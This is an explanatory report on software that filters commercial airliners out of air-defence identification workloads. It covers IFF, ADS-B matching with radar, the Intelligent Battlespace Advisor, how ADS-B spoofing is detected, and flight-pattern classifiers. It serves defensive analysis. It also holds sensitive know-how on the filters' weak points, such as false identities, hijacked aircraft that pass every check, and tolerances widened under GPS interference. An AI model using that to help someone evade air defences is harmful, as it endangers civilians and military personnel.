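# AI for combat identification in air and missile defence: filtering out commercial airliners

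## How air defences identify aircraft, and why airliners take up the effort

Combat identification is the task of deciding whether an object in the air is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, accurately enough to act on the answer. Air-defence crews have to make that decision for every aircraft, drone and missile their sensors pick up. Where airspace is open to civil traffic, most of these objects are usually civil aircraft, many of them airliners on routine flights. Crews still have to identify each one, which takes up people and sensors that are then unavailable for other work.

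An airliner filter is software that estimates which aircraft are commercial airliners and removes them from the list of aircraft to be identified. It can use fixed rules or a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from past examples how to sort new cases into classes. Either way, the filter acts before anyone has decided what to do about an aircraft.

### From radar echo to identity

When the airliner enters a military radar's coverage, its skin reflects part of each pulse the radar sends out, and the echo gives a direction and a distance. A single echo is weak evidence of an aircraft, since birds and weather also reflect pulses. When later echoes appear where a moving aircraft should be, software joins them into a track, the defence system's record of one moving object. The track then appears as a symbol on the air picture, the shared display of all tracks and their assigned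 identities.

Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-01 Counterair Operations*, a ground unit called a control and reporting centre detects, tracks and identifies the aircraft in its sector. It also orders fighters into the air and coordinates the missile batteries, so a backlog in one job can delay the others.

A new track has no identity. The usual identity categories come from STANAG 1241, a NATO standardisation agreement. The US Department of Defense reproduces them in *MIL-STD-2525D*, its standard for military symbols.

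| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification, though the system can already report it |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track and has not identified it |
| Assumed friend | The track's characteristics, behaviour or origin lead the defenders to assume it is a friend |
| Friend | The track belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group |
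| Neutral | The track neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | The track is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality |
| Hostile | The track's characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces |

A pending track has not yet been evaluated, while an unknown track has been evaluated but not identified, so it may need a second look that takes more work. The list has no "airliner" category. A foreign airliner would normally be classed as neutral, while one from an allied country could fit the definition of a friend. The agreement also uses "zombie" for a suspect air track that obeys air traffic control rules or follows a recognised traffic pattern, so flying like an airliner does not by itself clear an aircraft.

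The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the US joint manual on air and missile threats, distinguishes two broad ways for defenders to move the airliner out of pending. Positive identification relies on physical or technical evidence, such as a transponder reply, a visual sighting, the aircraft's electronic emissions or its point of origin. Procedural identification depends on whether the aircraft follows airspace rules. An aircraft counts as friendly for as long as it keeps to the right corridor, altitude and timing, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else positively identifies it. The manual also describes the identification matrix, a logic tree for sorting each track into a category and following it while it stays in the area.

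That last part takes more effort than it seems to, because an identity is attached to a track, and tracks can be lost. A 1999 NATO briefing slide, *UAV Identification*, lists frequent re-identification after track loss among the consequences of poor tracking. Identities can also become ambiguous when tracks cross. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, describes an adversary and a civilian aircraft whose tracks meet and then separate. The system had identified both aircraft before they met but cannot tell them apart afterwards, so an accurate display has to show that either track could be the adversary. If new evidence then shows that one is the civilian, the system can conclude that the other is the adversary. Recognising an airliner can therefore help identify an adversary as well as shorten the list, but Farrell's deduction holds only if both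 identities were right before the tracks crossed.

### IFF and the missing reply

The quickest way to learn whether an aircraft is friendly is to query it by radio. In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator sends the query and a transponder aboard the aircraft returns a coded reply. Britain's Royal Air Force fielded one of the first such systems. According to European Security & Defence (2022), the Chain Home radars on the English coast could detect aircraft about 160 kilometres away but could not distinguish British aircraft from German ones without the coded reply.

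Civil air traffic control adopted the same idea under the name secondary surveillance radar. The ground station sends a query at 1,030 megahertz, and the aircraft answers at 1,090 megahertz with its identity and altitude. Heavy traffic soon caused problems, because two aircraft close together would answer the same query at once and garble each other's replies. In 1968 the US Department of Transportation set up a committee on the growth of air traffic, and the work that followed led to Mode S, which gives every aircraft its own 24-bit address and lets the radar query one aircraft at a time. Mode S transponders can also send the unprompted position broadcasts known as ADS-B.

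NATO's current military version, Mode 5, encrypts both query and reply and changes its codes every few seconds. Its predecessor, Mode 4, changed codes once a day and lost its NATO certification on 30 June 2020.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is a friend, but a missing reply reveals little because it can have several causes. The transponder may have failed, or the aircraft may have turned so that its body blocks the antenna, which is why Mode 5 installations put one antenna on top and another underneath. An ally may not have fitted the new equipment. NATO leaves installation to its members and, when European Security & Defence asked, declined to predict when they would finish. Airliners do not carry the military codes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. European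 Security & Defence attributes the accident in part to the jet's faulty IFF.

Suppose 100 aircraft are in view: 90 airliners, eight friendly fighters, one of which has a broken transponder, and two hostile aircraft. Seven aircraft answer the military query and 93 stay silent. Only two of those 93 are hostile, so an operator who treated silence as hostility would be wrong about 98 times in 100. IFF confirms friends but does not sort the remaining aircraft, and in open airspace most of those are airliners. Their civil transponders do answer civil queries, which helps a great deal, but the replies carry no encryption to prove who sent them.

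### What identification uses up

Sorting the remainder takes limited resources, and researchers complain most about the limits of operator attention. Zhao, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Applying The Soar Architecture To Model Cognitive Functions In A Kill Chain*, a US Naval Postgraduate School project, described combat identification as still very manual and warned of cognitive overload. A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Large-Scale Cognitive Reasoning*, Zhao, Mooren and Derbinsky listed the difficulties aboard a warship as extremely little time, missing data beyond sensor range, different kinds of sources and several decision-makers. They wrote that the officers responsible are constantly overwhelmed. This is plausible but thinly documented. They cite a 2009 study of navy training for the overload and give no measurement of how long an operator spends on one track.

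Radar time is a second limit. A radar that steers its beam divides its time between searching for new objects, updating existing tracks and holding the beam on one object long enough to learn something about its shape. Longer holds, known as dwell, leave less time for searching. A camera can quickly show an aircraft's type in clear air, but it can point at only one object at a time and can't see through cloud. Farrell writes that imagery in general is among the most informative evidence, but tends to be sparse or to arrive late, when it may no longer be clear which track it belongs to.

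A radio call needs little equipment, but the wait for an answer is unpredictable. The controller has to choose a frequency that the crew is monitoring, address the right aircraft and allow time for a reply, and silence again proves nothing. Sending fighters to look is the slowest and most expensive method. The fighters have to take off, reach the object, get close enough to see it and return for fuel, and they cannot inspect anything else during that time.

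When these resources run short, commanders can require less evidence before identifying an aircraft as hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles may make it necessary to use less certain identification methods, at a higher risk of friendly fire, so that no attacker gets through. Time spent confirming that one aircraft is an airliner can therefore increase the chance of misidentifying another.

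### The Gripen over Poland

A decision to fire can depend on a single identification, as it did on 20 November 2026. Meier (2026), in *Swedish Gripen cleared to shoot down Russian missile over Poland*, reports that a Swedish Gripen fighter tried to intercept an object over Poland during a large Russian missile and drone attack on Ukraine. Polish commanders had preliminarily identified the object as a Kh-101 cruise missile. NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany had authorised pilots to decide for themselves whether to fire once the object met the requirements for identification and engagement. In bad weather, the pilot could not confirm what the object was by eye or with the aircraft's electro-optical sensors, and did not fire.

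The defenders had two Swedish Gripens and two Polish F-16s, supported by a Polish radar plane and a Dutch tanker, as well as active ground-based air defences. The Swedish mission lasted several hours and needed aerial refuelling. The Gripens were guarding a logistics hub for aid to Ukraine, on a two-month deployment that ended in November, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Swedish Gripen mission guarding Ukraine aid hub in Poland ends* (2026). Polish authorities had judged 11 approaching objects to be potential threats. Three crossed the border and came down in south-eastern Poland, and the defenders intercepted none of them. *Poland discloses why it didn’t shoot down Russian cruise missile* (Mukhina, 2026) gives the same count.

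Earlier in the year, Poland had loosened its rules to allow some engagements without visual identification if the defenders could establish the threat in other ways, but that change did not help here. Investigators were still trying to identify two of the three objects from their debris when Meier wrote.

The account of the conditional authorisation comes only from Lieutenant General Ireneusz Nowak, the Polish operational commander. The Swedish military confirmed that visibility was poor and that several targets were tracked, but did not independently disclose the authorisation. In Nowak's account, fighters, fuel and permission were all in place, so identification was plainly the bottleneck. An airliner filter would not have improved visibility, and nothing in his account suggests that civil traffic had distracted anyone. The defenders had already singled out the object. A filter can help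 only before that point, by getting sensors and fighters to the right track sooner, and only where airliners would otherwise take up those resources.

### The filter and its two errors

When the filter classifies a track as a commercial airliner, it dismisses the track, removing it from the list of those needing identification. The track stays on the display because controllers still need it to keep fighters and missiles clear of the aircraft. An operator can put a dismissed track back on the list.

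The filter can make two kinds of error. A wrong dismissal removes a track that is not a commercial airliner, while a needless check is effort spent identifying a track that is one. Requiring more proof before dismissing a track reduces wrong dismissals but leaves more airliners to check. How serious each error is and where to set the balance depend on the situation.

The invented air picture shows why a single accuracy figure misleads. Suppose the filter dismisses 83 airliners and one hostile aircraft from the list of 93 silent aircraft. Nine remain, including seven airliners that will be checked needlessly. Almost 99 per cent of the dismissals are correct, but the filter has also dismissed half of the hostile aircraft.

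Some weapon systems, including Patriot batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system, can already identify aircraft without an operator. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this saves work and time in crowded conditions, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or "inadvertent protection for the enemy". A filter that only dismisses tracks has a narrower role, and its errors would mainly protect the enemy.

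### Type, allegiance and intent

Much confusion about identification comes from treating three questions as one: what type of aircraft it is, whose it is, and what its operator intends to do. Each question requires different evidence.

Type describes the machine itself. Link 16, a military data network, sorts objects by category, such as air or land, then by platform, such as fighter, and then by specific model, such as F-16. None of these levels identifies the owner, since many countries fly the F-16. An airliner's shape does not establish its use either. The Polish radar plane in the Gripen incident was a Saab 340, a model built as a regional airliner, and the Dutch tanker was a converted Airbus A330.

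Air defences can sometimes tell which side an aircraft belongs to without knowing its type. The 1993 congressional report *Who Goes There* pointed out that long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an enemy aircraft from take-off, and there is little doubt about the allegiance of a fighter that took off from an enemy airfield. But allegiance does not reveal intent. The Joint Chiefs note that civil aircraft, including those operated by an adversary, may use international air corridors until the proper authority closes the route. An airliner can therefore belong to the other side without being a threat, while a hijacked airliner from a friendly country can be one.

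Military displays have sometimes shown an aircraft's civil status separately from its identity, such as friend or hostile. MIL-STD-2525C, an older edition of the US Department of Defense's symbol standard, allowed a purple fill for civilian tracks, while the shape of the symbol's frame still showed the identity. Suspect and hostile tracks stayed red even if they were civilian.

An airliner filter mainly identifies an aircraft's type, though routes and schedules give some evidence of its use. Operators can treat its output as a reason to stop spending effort on a track, but not as permission to shoot. US doctrine separates the authority to assign an identity, the authority to commit forces (for instance, by positioning a fighter) and the authority to engage. Under the NATO definition, even a hostile identity does not necessarily clear anyone to fire. Tracks that the filter does not identify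 as airliners may be military aircraft, private aircraft or airliners with poor data, so they stay pending or unknown until someone identifies them.

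## Recognising airliners from their broadcasts and flight plans

The easiest evidence to obtain that a radar track is an airliner is cooperative, meaning that the aircraft or its operator supplies it. The aircraft answers civil radar queries and broadcasts its identity, position and speed by ADS-B, and the airline files a flight plan with the route and times. Software can compare this information with the track almost at once.

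*Air Traffic Security* (Leonardi, Di Gregorio and Di Fausto, 2017) describes an ADS-B message as four opening pulses followed by 112 bits of data. The data include the aircraft's Mode S address and a 24-bit checksum for detecting transmission errors. Some messages carry the flight's identification, while others carry the aircraft's position and altitude or its velocity. An aircraft sends each type of message at a different rate, ranging from twice a second to once every five seconds.

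Anyone with a receiver can pick up ADS-B broadcasts. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Salcido, Kendall and Zhao studied them as an aid to combat identification in *Analysis of Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Data* (2017). They noted that a receiver cost about $100, and they counted more than 7,000 aircraft in one hour of data. They judged ADS-B a reliable source for tracking commercial aircraft.

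### From broadcast to dismissal

The simplest airliner filter needs no machine learning. It receives a broadcast, finds the matching radar track, looks up the aircraft and its flight plan, checks whether the flight is where it should be, and then dismisses the track or alerts the operator.

The broadcast and the radar detection rarely happen at the same moment, so to find the right track, the filter first moves the broadcast position forward by the aircraft's speed multiplied by the elapsed time. For example, an airliner flying at 230 metres per second covers 920 metres in four seconds. The filter then measures the distance from this predicted position to the radar detection.

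The distance to allow between a radar track and a broadcast position depends on the errors in both. If the errors are independent and typically 300 metres for the radar and 100 metres for the broadcast, the combined error is √(300² + 100²), or about 316 metres. A tolerance of three times that, about 950 metres, would accept nearly all genuine pairs. A wider tolerance would also pair broadcasts with the wrong tracks, especially where aircraft fly close together.

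With the track found, the filter looks up the 24-bit address in an aircraft register to get the type and operator. The flight identification leads to the flight plan. The filter can now check that the right airline operates the aircraft, that the route passes through the place where the radar detected it, and that the altitude and time fit. Here are two invented tracks:

| Check | Track A | Track B |
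|---|---|---|
| Distance between predicted and radar positions | 350 metres | 9 kilometres |
| Aircraft in the register | Airbus A320, in airline service | Boeing 737, in airline service |
| Route | Passes through the radar position | Passes through the broadcast position |
| Timing | 30 minutes early, with a 100-knot tailwind | On time |
| Result | Dismiss | Keep on the list and alert |

Track A would fail a crude timing check. Suppose the plan covers 1,240 nautical miles at 450 knots in still air, which takes two hours and 45 minutes. With a 100-knot tailwind, the aircraft's ground speed is 550 knots and the flight takes two hours and 15 minutes. Levick (2023), in *AOS drives AI innovation*, reports a similar example from Andrew Lucas, managing director of the Australian company Agent Oriented Software (AOS). AOS's software estimates the wind from the airspeeds and ground speeds of civil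 aircraft, so it can account for an early arrival that a simpler system would flag. Airlines normally allow for forecast winds in their flight plans, so a real gap of half an hour would more often come from a changed departure time.

Track B has a plausible identity, but its radar echo does not match its broadcast position. The filter may have paired the broadcast with another aircraft's track, interference may have corrupted the aircraft's calculated position, or someone may be transmitting false data. The mismatch does not show which of these happened, so it justifies only further investigation. If other airliners nearby show a similar displacement, interference is the most likely cause.

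A filter also needs current flight plans. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen, the safety chief of the airline association IATA, warns that airspace can close at short notice. Between March and October 2026, disruption to Middle East airspace added a net 73.3 million kilometres to the flights it affected. Software that compared those flights with their usual routes would have flagged airliners that were only following new instructions.

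### The Intelligent Battlespace Advisor

AOS built a similar system, the Intelligent Battlespace Advisor, for the Royal Australian Air Force. Defence Connect's *Using AI to enhance air and missile defence* describes it as a proof of concept, sponsored by Air Force Headquarters with funding from Australia's Defence Innovation Hub. In 2018, AOS demonstrated the surveillance part to headquarters staff and two air force units, 41 Wing and 42 Wing.

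The software checked every track against several live databases and information streams. When it found an inconsistency, it attached an alert to the track summarising the findings. It also monitored how each aircraft flew. Defence Connect gives the example of an aircraft on its normal route that suddenly descends after losing cabin pressure. Such an aircraft needs help, so an alert does not mean that a track is hostile.

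The Advisor gives each track its own software agent, a small program that runs checks on that track alone. The agents look up commercial flight plans and use weather models to separate routine passenger flights from anything more threatening. Bergmann (2023) writes in *From Hypersonics to Large Balloons* that 1,000 tracks would not be unusual for a large air-defence system.

These agents follow written procedures and do not learn patterns from past traffic. AOS calls the design "beliefs, desires and intentions". The beliefs are stored facts about the track, the desires are goals set by the programmers, and the intentions are the procedures currently running. An operator can trace an alert back to the procedure that produced it and have an analyst change the logic. This matters to operators, and Levick quotes one who complained that earlier decision aids produced nuisance alerts that nobody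 could switch off.

Another advantage, according to an unnamed defence expert quoted by Defence Connect, is that the Advisor needs no previously recorded data, so it can still help in unfamiliar situations. Written rules do not depend on old traffic, but someone still has to think of each kind of inconsistency in advance, which limits this advantage.

Defence Connect does not report how many ordinary airliners set off alerts, or how many suspicious tracks the Advisor missed. The second number matters more, because the Advisor is meant to let operators concentrate on the outliers. In practice, they would dismiss a track without an alert, and nobody would notice if that was a mistake. The expert thought that a developed version could bring significant gains in efficiency, and Lucas told Levick that the system can significantly reduce false alarms, but neither gave a figure.

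By early 2023 the Advisor had become part of Northrop Grumman Australia's bid for AIR6500, a programme to link Australia's air-defence sensors and weapons. Bergmann reported that Australia was still comparing this bid with one from Lockheed Martin. Australia chose Lockheed Martin later that year, so the Advisor did not enter service through AIR6500.

### Why a broadcast is weak proof

An ADS-B receiver cannot confirm who sent a message. The checksum shows only that the data arrived intact, not that it is true. Leonardi and colleagues explained in 2017 that the engineers who introduced the protocol about two decades earlier did not expect radio attacks to become as easy as cheap programmable radios have made them. The engineers included neither encryption nor authentication (proof of the sender's identity).

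Broadcasts can also be wrong by accident. Salcido and colleagues note that pilots enter some of the fields by hand. They also found flights that a receiver had detected only once, with nonsensical coordinates, some in mid-ocean with no ground receiver in range. Their maps had gaps where there should have been traffic but no station was close enough to pick it up. A track without a broadcast may therefore be an airliner outside receiver coverage.

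Adding authentication now would be difficult. The United States and Europe have required ADS-B equipment on many aircraft since 2020. In the 2025 journal article *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection*, Ahmed, Masood and colleagues warn that changing the message format would make the installed equipment obsolete. Most proposed defences therefore leave the broadcasts unchanged and try to detect false ones at the receiver.

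If a broadcast position agrees with a radar track, the transmitter is probably on that aircraft, but its broadcast identity could still be false. Checking the flight plan makes a false identity harder to sustain, because the real flight has its own route and timetable. A hijacked airliner would have a correct identity and could pass every check in the table.

### Satellite-navigation interference

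ADS-B can also go wrong because of interference with satellite navigation rather than with the broadcasts. Aircraft usually get the position they transmit from GPS or another satellite-navigation system. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the aircraft may have no position to send. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so an ordinary airliner may broadcast the wrong position.

*ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) cites industry tracking that found GNSS interference affected more than 1,500 flights a day in 2025, and more than 122,000 in the first four months of that year. The four-month total averages only about 1,000 a day, so either interference increased later in the year or the two counts used different methods. Careen puts worldwide traffic in 2025 at 38.7 million flights, or about 106,000 a day, so even the higher figure is only about 1.4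 per cent of flights.

That average understates the problem for air defenders, because the interference is concentrated in places where many of them work. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 article from the US Congress's audit office, lists growing hotspots in the Middle East, eastern Europe, south-east Asia and the Baltic region.

Latvia's air traffic service publishes one of the clearer series. LETA's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026) gives the number of cases recorded in Latvian airspace:

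| Period | Recorded cases |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26 |
| 2023 | 342 |
| 2024 | 820 |
| 2025 | 1,276 |
| January to October 2026 | 848 |

The 2026 figure is 27.7 per cent lower than that for the same months of 2025, but still far above the 2022 level. Latvia's civil aviation agency says the interference does not endanger flights, because crews have other ways to navigate. Those don't help an airliner filter, because the aircraft may broadcast a wrong position or none at all even when the crew know exactly where they are.

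Each affected airliner then looks like Track B. Many may do so at once, and the filter would return them all to the list when defenders may already be busy. Operators could stop the alerts by widening the tolerance from 950 metres to ten kilometres, but the filter would then accept more false pairings and could dismiss the wrong tracks. It is usually safer to leave the airliners on the list, even though this leads to needless checks.

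Barodzka explains that public maps such as GPSJAM find interference by analysing ADS-B broadcasts. A filter could use the same approach to recognise areas where positions have become unreliable. However, the maps show what aircraft experienced in the air, which may differ from conditions on the ground, and they cannot show interference where no equipped aircraft is flying.

Civil authorities may not be able to give a live warning either. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no defined way to monitor and detect every kind of radio threat in real time. FAA officials told the auditors that budget constraints were a key obstacle to this. The agency investigates incidents only after someone reports them. A 2022 spoofing incident around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures. Controllers had to fall back on radar, and crews had to use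 ground-based navigation aids.

### Measuring the position independently

An air-defence filter starts with a radar track, which gives it an advantage over a civil receiver that relies on ADS-B alone. If a broadcast reports an aircraft that does not exist, there is no radar echo and so no track for the filter to dismiss. The false broadcast does not hide anything, though it may still distract operators, particularly beyond radar range.

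*A Machine Learning Approach for the Detection of Injection Attacks on ADS-B* (Price, Ould Slimane and colleagues, 2023) describes the practical problems of comparing broadcasts with radar. The two sources update at different rates and have different accuracy, which makes it hard to draw one clear path for the aircraft. Price and colleagues were considering secondary radar, which depends on the transponder's reply. A military radar that detects echoes does not need that reply, so it can check the position of an aircraft whose transponder is silent or wrong.

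Multilateration is another independent check. Several ground receivers record when the same transmission reaches them. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a difference of ten microseconds between two receivers means that the aircraft is about three kilometres closer to one than the other. Each difference narrows down where the aircraft can be. Four receivers give three independent differences, enough to calculate the aircraft's position in three dimensions without using the position in the message.

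Price and colleagues note that the method is reliable only where at least four receivers can pick up the aircraft, and that good sites can be hard to find. This seriously limits its use over the sea or near a front line. The receivers also need closely matched clocks, which many installations get from satellite navigation, so interference with those signals on the ground could affect this check too.

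### Learned detectors of false messages

To avoid the cost of extra receivers, researchers have trained software to recognise false messages from their contents. Price and colleagues collected one hour of real messages from within 50 kilometres of New York's John F. Kennedy airport. They then used scripts to generate false messages that altered an aircraft's path or speed, or added aircraft that did not exist. Of the 17,590 samples, 7,978 were real and 9,612 were false.

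The paper's best model had a "detection rate" of 99.05 per cent, which the paper's formula defines as the share of all samples, real and false, that the model classified correctly. Its false-alarm rate was 0.76 per cent and its rate of missed attacks was 1.10 per cent.

Ahmed and colleagues used more data and more kinds of attack. They downloaded 180,716 real messages from OpenSky, a network of volunteer receivers, and generated 163,490 false ones of nine kinds in an air traffic simulator. They trained three models on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model had to recognise real messages and name the kind of attack in false ones. The most accurate model, DeepGBM, which combines decision trees with a neural network, was right 98.07 per cent of the time. The other two scored 96.17 and 92.7 per cent.

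DeepGBM recognised all but one of 4,057 messages from non-existent aircraft, but it did badly on genuine messages that arrived late, a weakness hidden by the average. The article's text reports 160 correct out of 317, or about 50 per cent, while the results table gives 34 per cent. Either figure is plausible, because a delayed message contains nothing unusual. The radar comparison could catch many of these cases without machine learning. An airliner flying at 230 metres per second travels 2.3 kilometres in ten seconds, so a message ten seconds late would put it well outside the 950-metre tolerance.

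None of these test attacks was realistic enough to show how a detector would perform in use. Ahmed and colleagues took all their real messages from OpenSky and all their false ones from the simulator, so a model can score well by learning how the simulator's output differs from real traffic, even if those differences have nothing to do with deception. Price and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from real messages, but they calculated the signal strength and frequency shift from formulas instead of measuring them, and a real receiver records noisier signals. Their real messages also came from one airport and one hour, so the results may not carry over to other regions.

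The mix of attacks suits civil air traffic control better than an airliner filter. Messages from non-existent aircraft, which radar already exposes, made up 58 per cent of Price and colleagues' false samples. The danger for the filter is a real aircraft broadcasting a false identity. DeepGBM recognised 97 per cent of the messages in the aircraft-spoofing category, though these also came from the simulator.

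DeepGBM would also raise many false alarms, because it misclassified about 1 per cent of the real messages as attacks. If 100 airliners each sent one message a second, the system would receive 6,000 messages a minute and raise roughly 60 false alarms. A usable detector would have to combine many messages before alerting anyone, and the reported scores do not show how well that would work. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not detect attacks in real time, and they call for tests against attackers who try to defeat it.

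### Fingerprinting the transmitter

Another defence is to examine the radio signal rather than the contents of the message. Transponders built to the same standard still have slightly different components, which can leave a recognisable trace in the signal. A receiver that has recorded an aircraft's trace can check whether later messages with the same address came from a similar transmitter.

Leonardi and colleagues tested the idea with 660,182 messages from 676 aircraft, recorded over four days in November 2016 from a university roof in Rome. They measured the signal's phase, meaning how far the radio wave has moved through its cycle, at each of the 112 data pulses. The aviation standards put no limits on phase, so it varies between manufacturers' equipment. They found seven kinds of pattern and trained a small neural network to recognise them. On messages from the second day, the network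 chose the right pattern 91.4 per cent of the time.

The system assigned an aircraft to a pattern if at least 85 per cent of 200 messages agreed. From then on it examined messages in groups of ten and raised an alarm if more than four had the wrong pattern. It gave false alarms in 3.6 per cent of tests and detected between 64 and 100 per cent of the simulated attacks, depending on the type of transmitter and on whether the real aircraft was also broadcasting.

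When the researchers required more than six wrong messages in ten, the false-alarm rate stayed at 3.6 per cent, but detection fell as low as 12.7 per cent where real and false messages arrived together. They point out that ordinary position tracking would expose this, because the same address would appear in two places.

The larger problem was that the system could assign a stable pattern to only 291 of the 676 aircraft (43 per cent). The rest had no consistent pattern or produced so many alarms that an operator would have to review them. Seven patterns are also far too few to identify individual aircraft, because the system cannot tell apart two transmitters that share a pattern. On the first day, more than half of the aircraft that the researchers could classify had the same pattern.

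A more recent experiment aimed to recognise one particular aircraft. In *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Preamble Classification for Spoofing Detection*, Quek, Hua and Lin used only the opening pulses, which last eight microseconds and are the same in every message. They recorded 255 live signals from 12 sources in Singapore in one hour, under noisy conditions. Their five best neural networks had an average precision of 94 to 98 per cent, meaning that nearly all the signals they attributed to the chosen aircraft did come from it.

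Overall accuracy was only 52 to 64 per cent, because the networks rejected many signals that did come from that aircraft. For an airliner filter, such errors are less serious than wrongly accepting a signal, since a rejection leads to a needless check while a wrong acceptance could lead to a wrong dismissal. However, the researchers consider 99 per cent precision necessary, and 255 signals are too few to show that a system has reached it. They also tested their networks only on signals from other ordinary aircraft, not on deliberate imitations.

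## Recognising airliners from how they fly

Radar can track an aircraft that broadcasts nothing. Airliners are recognisable from their motion because they climb steadily, cruise high and fast, turn rarely, and descend towards an airport. A classifier can learn this pattern from aircraft of known identity, then look for it in the track of an unknown one.

### Training on aircraft that broadcast

Radar tracks make poor training data because most of them have no label identifying the aircraft. ADS-B recordings contain both the aircraft's motion and its identity, and Dästner and co-authors (2021) describe in *IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems* how to train a classifier on them. Each point on a recorded path has labels, such as the aircraft's type and whether it is military. Software summarises the whole flight, or a recent stretch of it, as a set of numbers called features. Training then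 finds combinations of features that predict the label.

A decision tree, one of the simplest classifiers, applies a series of yes-or-no tests. A hypothetical tree might check whether a track's average altitude is above 8,000 metres, then whether the aircraft has turned through less than 90 degrees in total. If 99 per cent of the training tracks that met both conditions were airliners, a new track that meets them gets a score of 0.99. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. After training, the classifier needs only the features, which software can also calculate from a radar track.

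### What the features measure

Zhao (2019), in *Demonstrating a Tactical Server Concept Leveraging Big Data, Deep Analytics, Machine Learning*, used 15 features to pick out commercial flights:

| Quantity | Features calculated from the track so far |
|---|---|
| Altitude | Average, average change, average absolute change, total change, total absolute change |
| Speed | Average, average change, average absolute change, total change, total absolute change |
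| Heading | Average change, average absolute change, total change, total absolute change |
| Time | Duration of the track |

An absolute change ignores direction, so left and right turns add up instead of cancelling out. If an aircraft flies a figure of eight, with one full circle in each direction, its total heading change is zero, the same as for an airliner flying straight, but its total absolute change is 720 degrees. The classifier also needs the track's duration, because totals grow with time. Ninety degrees of turning is unremarkable over a two-hour flight but may matter in a track two minutes old.

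Altitude and speed together indicate an aircraft's type better than either does alone. Dästner and co-authors combine them in a formula for the aircraft's energy, mgh + ½mv², where m is its mass, g gravitational acceleration, h its altitude and v its speed. An airliner at 11,000 metres and 230 metres per second has about 134 kilojoules of energy per kilogram, compared with about 21 for a light aircraft at 2,000 metres and 60 metres per second. Few small aircraft have the engine power to reach the airliner's combination of altitude and speed.

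*Classi-Fly* (Strohmeier, Lenders and colleagues, 2019), a project of the Swiss armed forces' research agency and Oxford University, measured how much of the uncertainty about an aircraft's category each feature of its flight removes on its own. One component of horizontal velocity removed the most, 16.6 per cent, and several measures of acceleration removed 14 to 16 per cent. Flight duration removed 10.4 per cent and heading 8.7 per cent. No feature came close to determining the category alone, so a classifier has to combine them.

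### Rules that change with experience

The Naval Postgraduate School in California, where Zhao works, had been studying combat identification for several years before the 2019 test. In a master's thesis there, *Reinforcement learning applications to combat identification*, Mooren (2017) connected identification methods to Soar, open-source software from the University of Michigan that models human reasoning with if-then rules. Soar's reinforcement-learning module, Soar-RL, gives each rule numerical preferences for the possible decisions and adjusts them according to rewards.

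Zhao and colleagues worked through an example in their 2017 paper with three invented rules:

| Condition | Preference for "hostile" | Preference for "non-hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is inside a given area | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| It is below a given altitude | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| It gives a Mode 4 reply | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

For an aircraft that meets all three conditions, the preferences add up to about 0.2 for hostile and 2.8 for non-hostile, so Soar-RL chooses non-hostile. A teacher who knows the truth then gives a reward of 1 for a correct decision or −1 for a wrong one. Soar-RL moves the total for the chosen answer 30 per cent of the way towards the reward. Here the decision is correct, so the change is 0.3 × (1 − 2.8), or −0.54, which Soar-RL divides equally among the three rules. The first rule's preference for non-hostile falls from about 1.00 to 0.82.

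The correct decision lowered the preferences because they had added up to more than the reward. A wrong decision would have lowered each by 0.38, about twice as much. Over many corrections, decisions that are usually right end up with higher totals than those that are usually wrong.

The team tried this on eight invented tracks, three of them hostile. Before training, Soar-RL called all eight non-hostile, scoring 62.5 per cent. After 100 passes through the same eight tracks, it classified them all correctly. This shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it would classify unfamiliar aircraft.

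Experts can write the first rules, and lexical link analysis can suggest more. This text-mining method finds words that often occur together. To use it on ADS-B data, Salcido and colleagues turned ranges of numbers into words, such as one for an average altitude below 9,190 feet (2,800 metres) and another for an average speed below 135 miles per hour. These two words often appeared together, as expected, since low-flying aircraft tend to be slow. Such a pair can become the condition of a rule, and Soar-RL can then adjust its preferences.

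The method needs no labels, so it can also reveal unusual combinations. Salcido and colleagues treated average altitudes above roughly 39,600 feet as potentially suspicious because such altitudes are close to the limit for commercial aircraft. But some airliners and many business jets cruise that high.

### The test on 340,000 tracks

In 2019 Zhao combined Soar-RL with lexical link analysis and compared the combination with five standard classifiers. The training data were 1.3 million ADS-B tracks from 10 to 13 June 2016, and the test data were 340,000 tracks from 14 June. About 98 per cent of the test tracks were commercial.

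Each method scored every test track for how likely it was to be commercial and ranked the tracks by score. Zhao then divided the ranking in half, treated the top 170,000 tracks as predicted commercial, and calculated how many in each half really were:

| Method | Commercial tracks in the top half | Commercial tracks in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.44% | 96.59% |
| Decision tree | 99.32% | 96.71% |
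| k-nearest neighbours | 99.32% | 96.71% |
| Random forest | 99.27% | 96.77% |
| Soar-RL | 99.23% | 96.81% |
| Naive Bayes | 99.03% | 97.02% |

Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities based on each feature, as if the features were independent. K-nearest neighbours gives a track the most common label among the training tracks closest to it.

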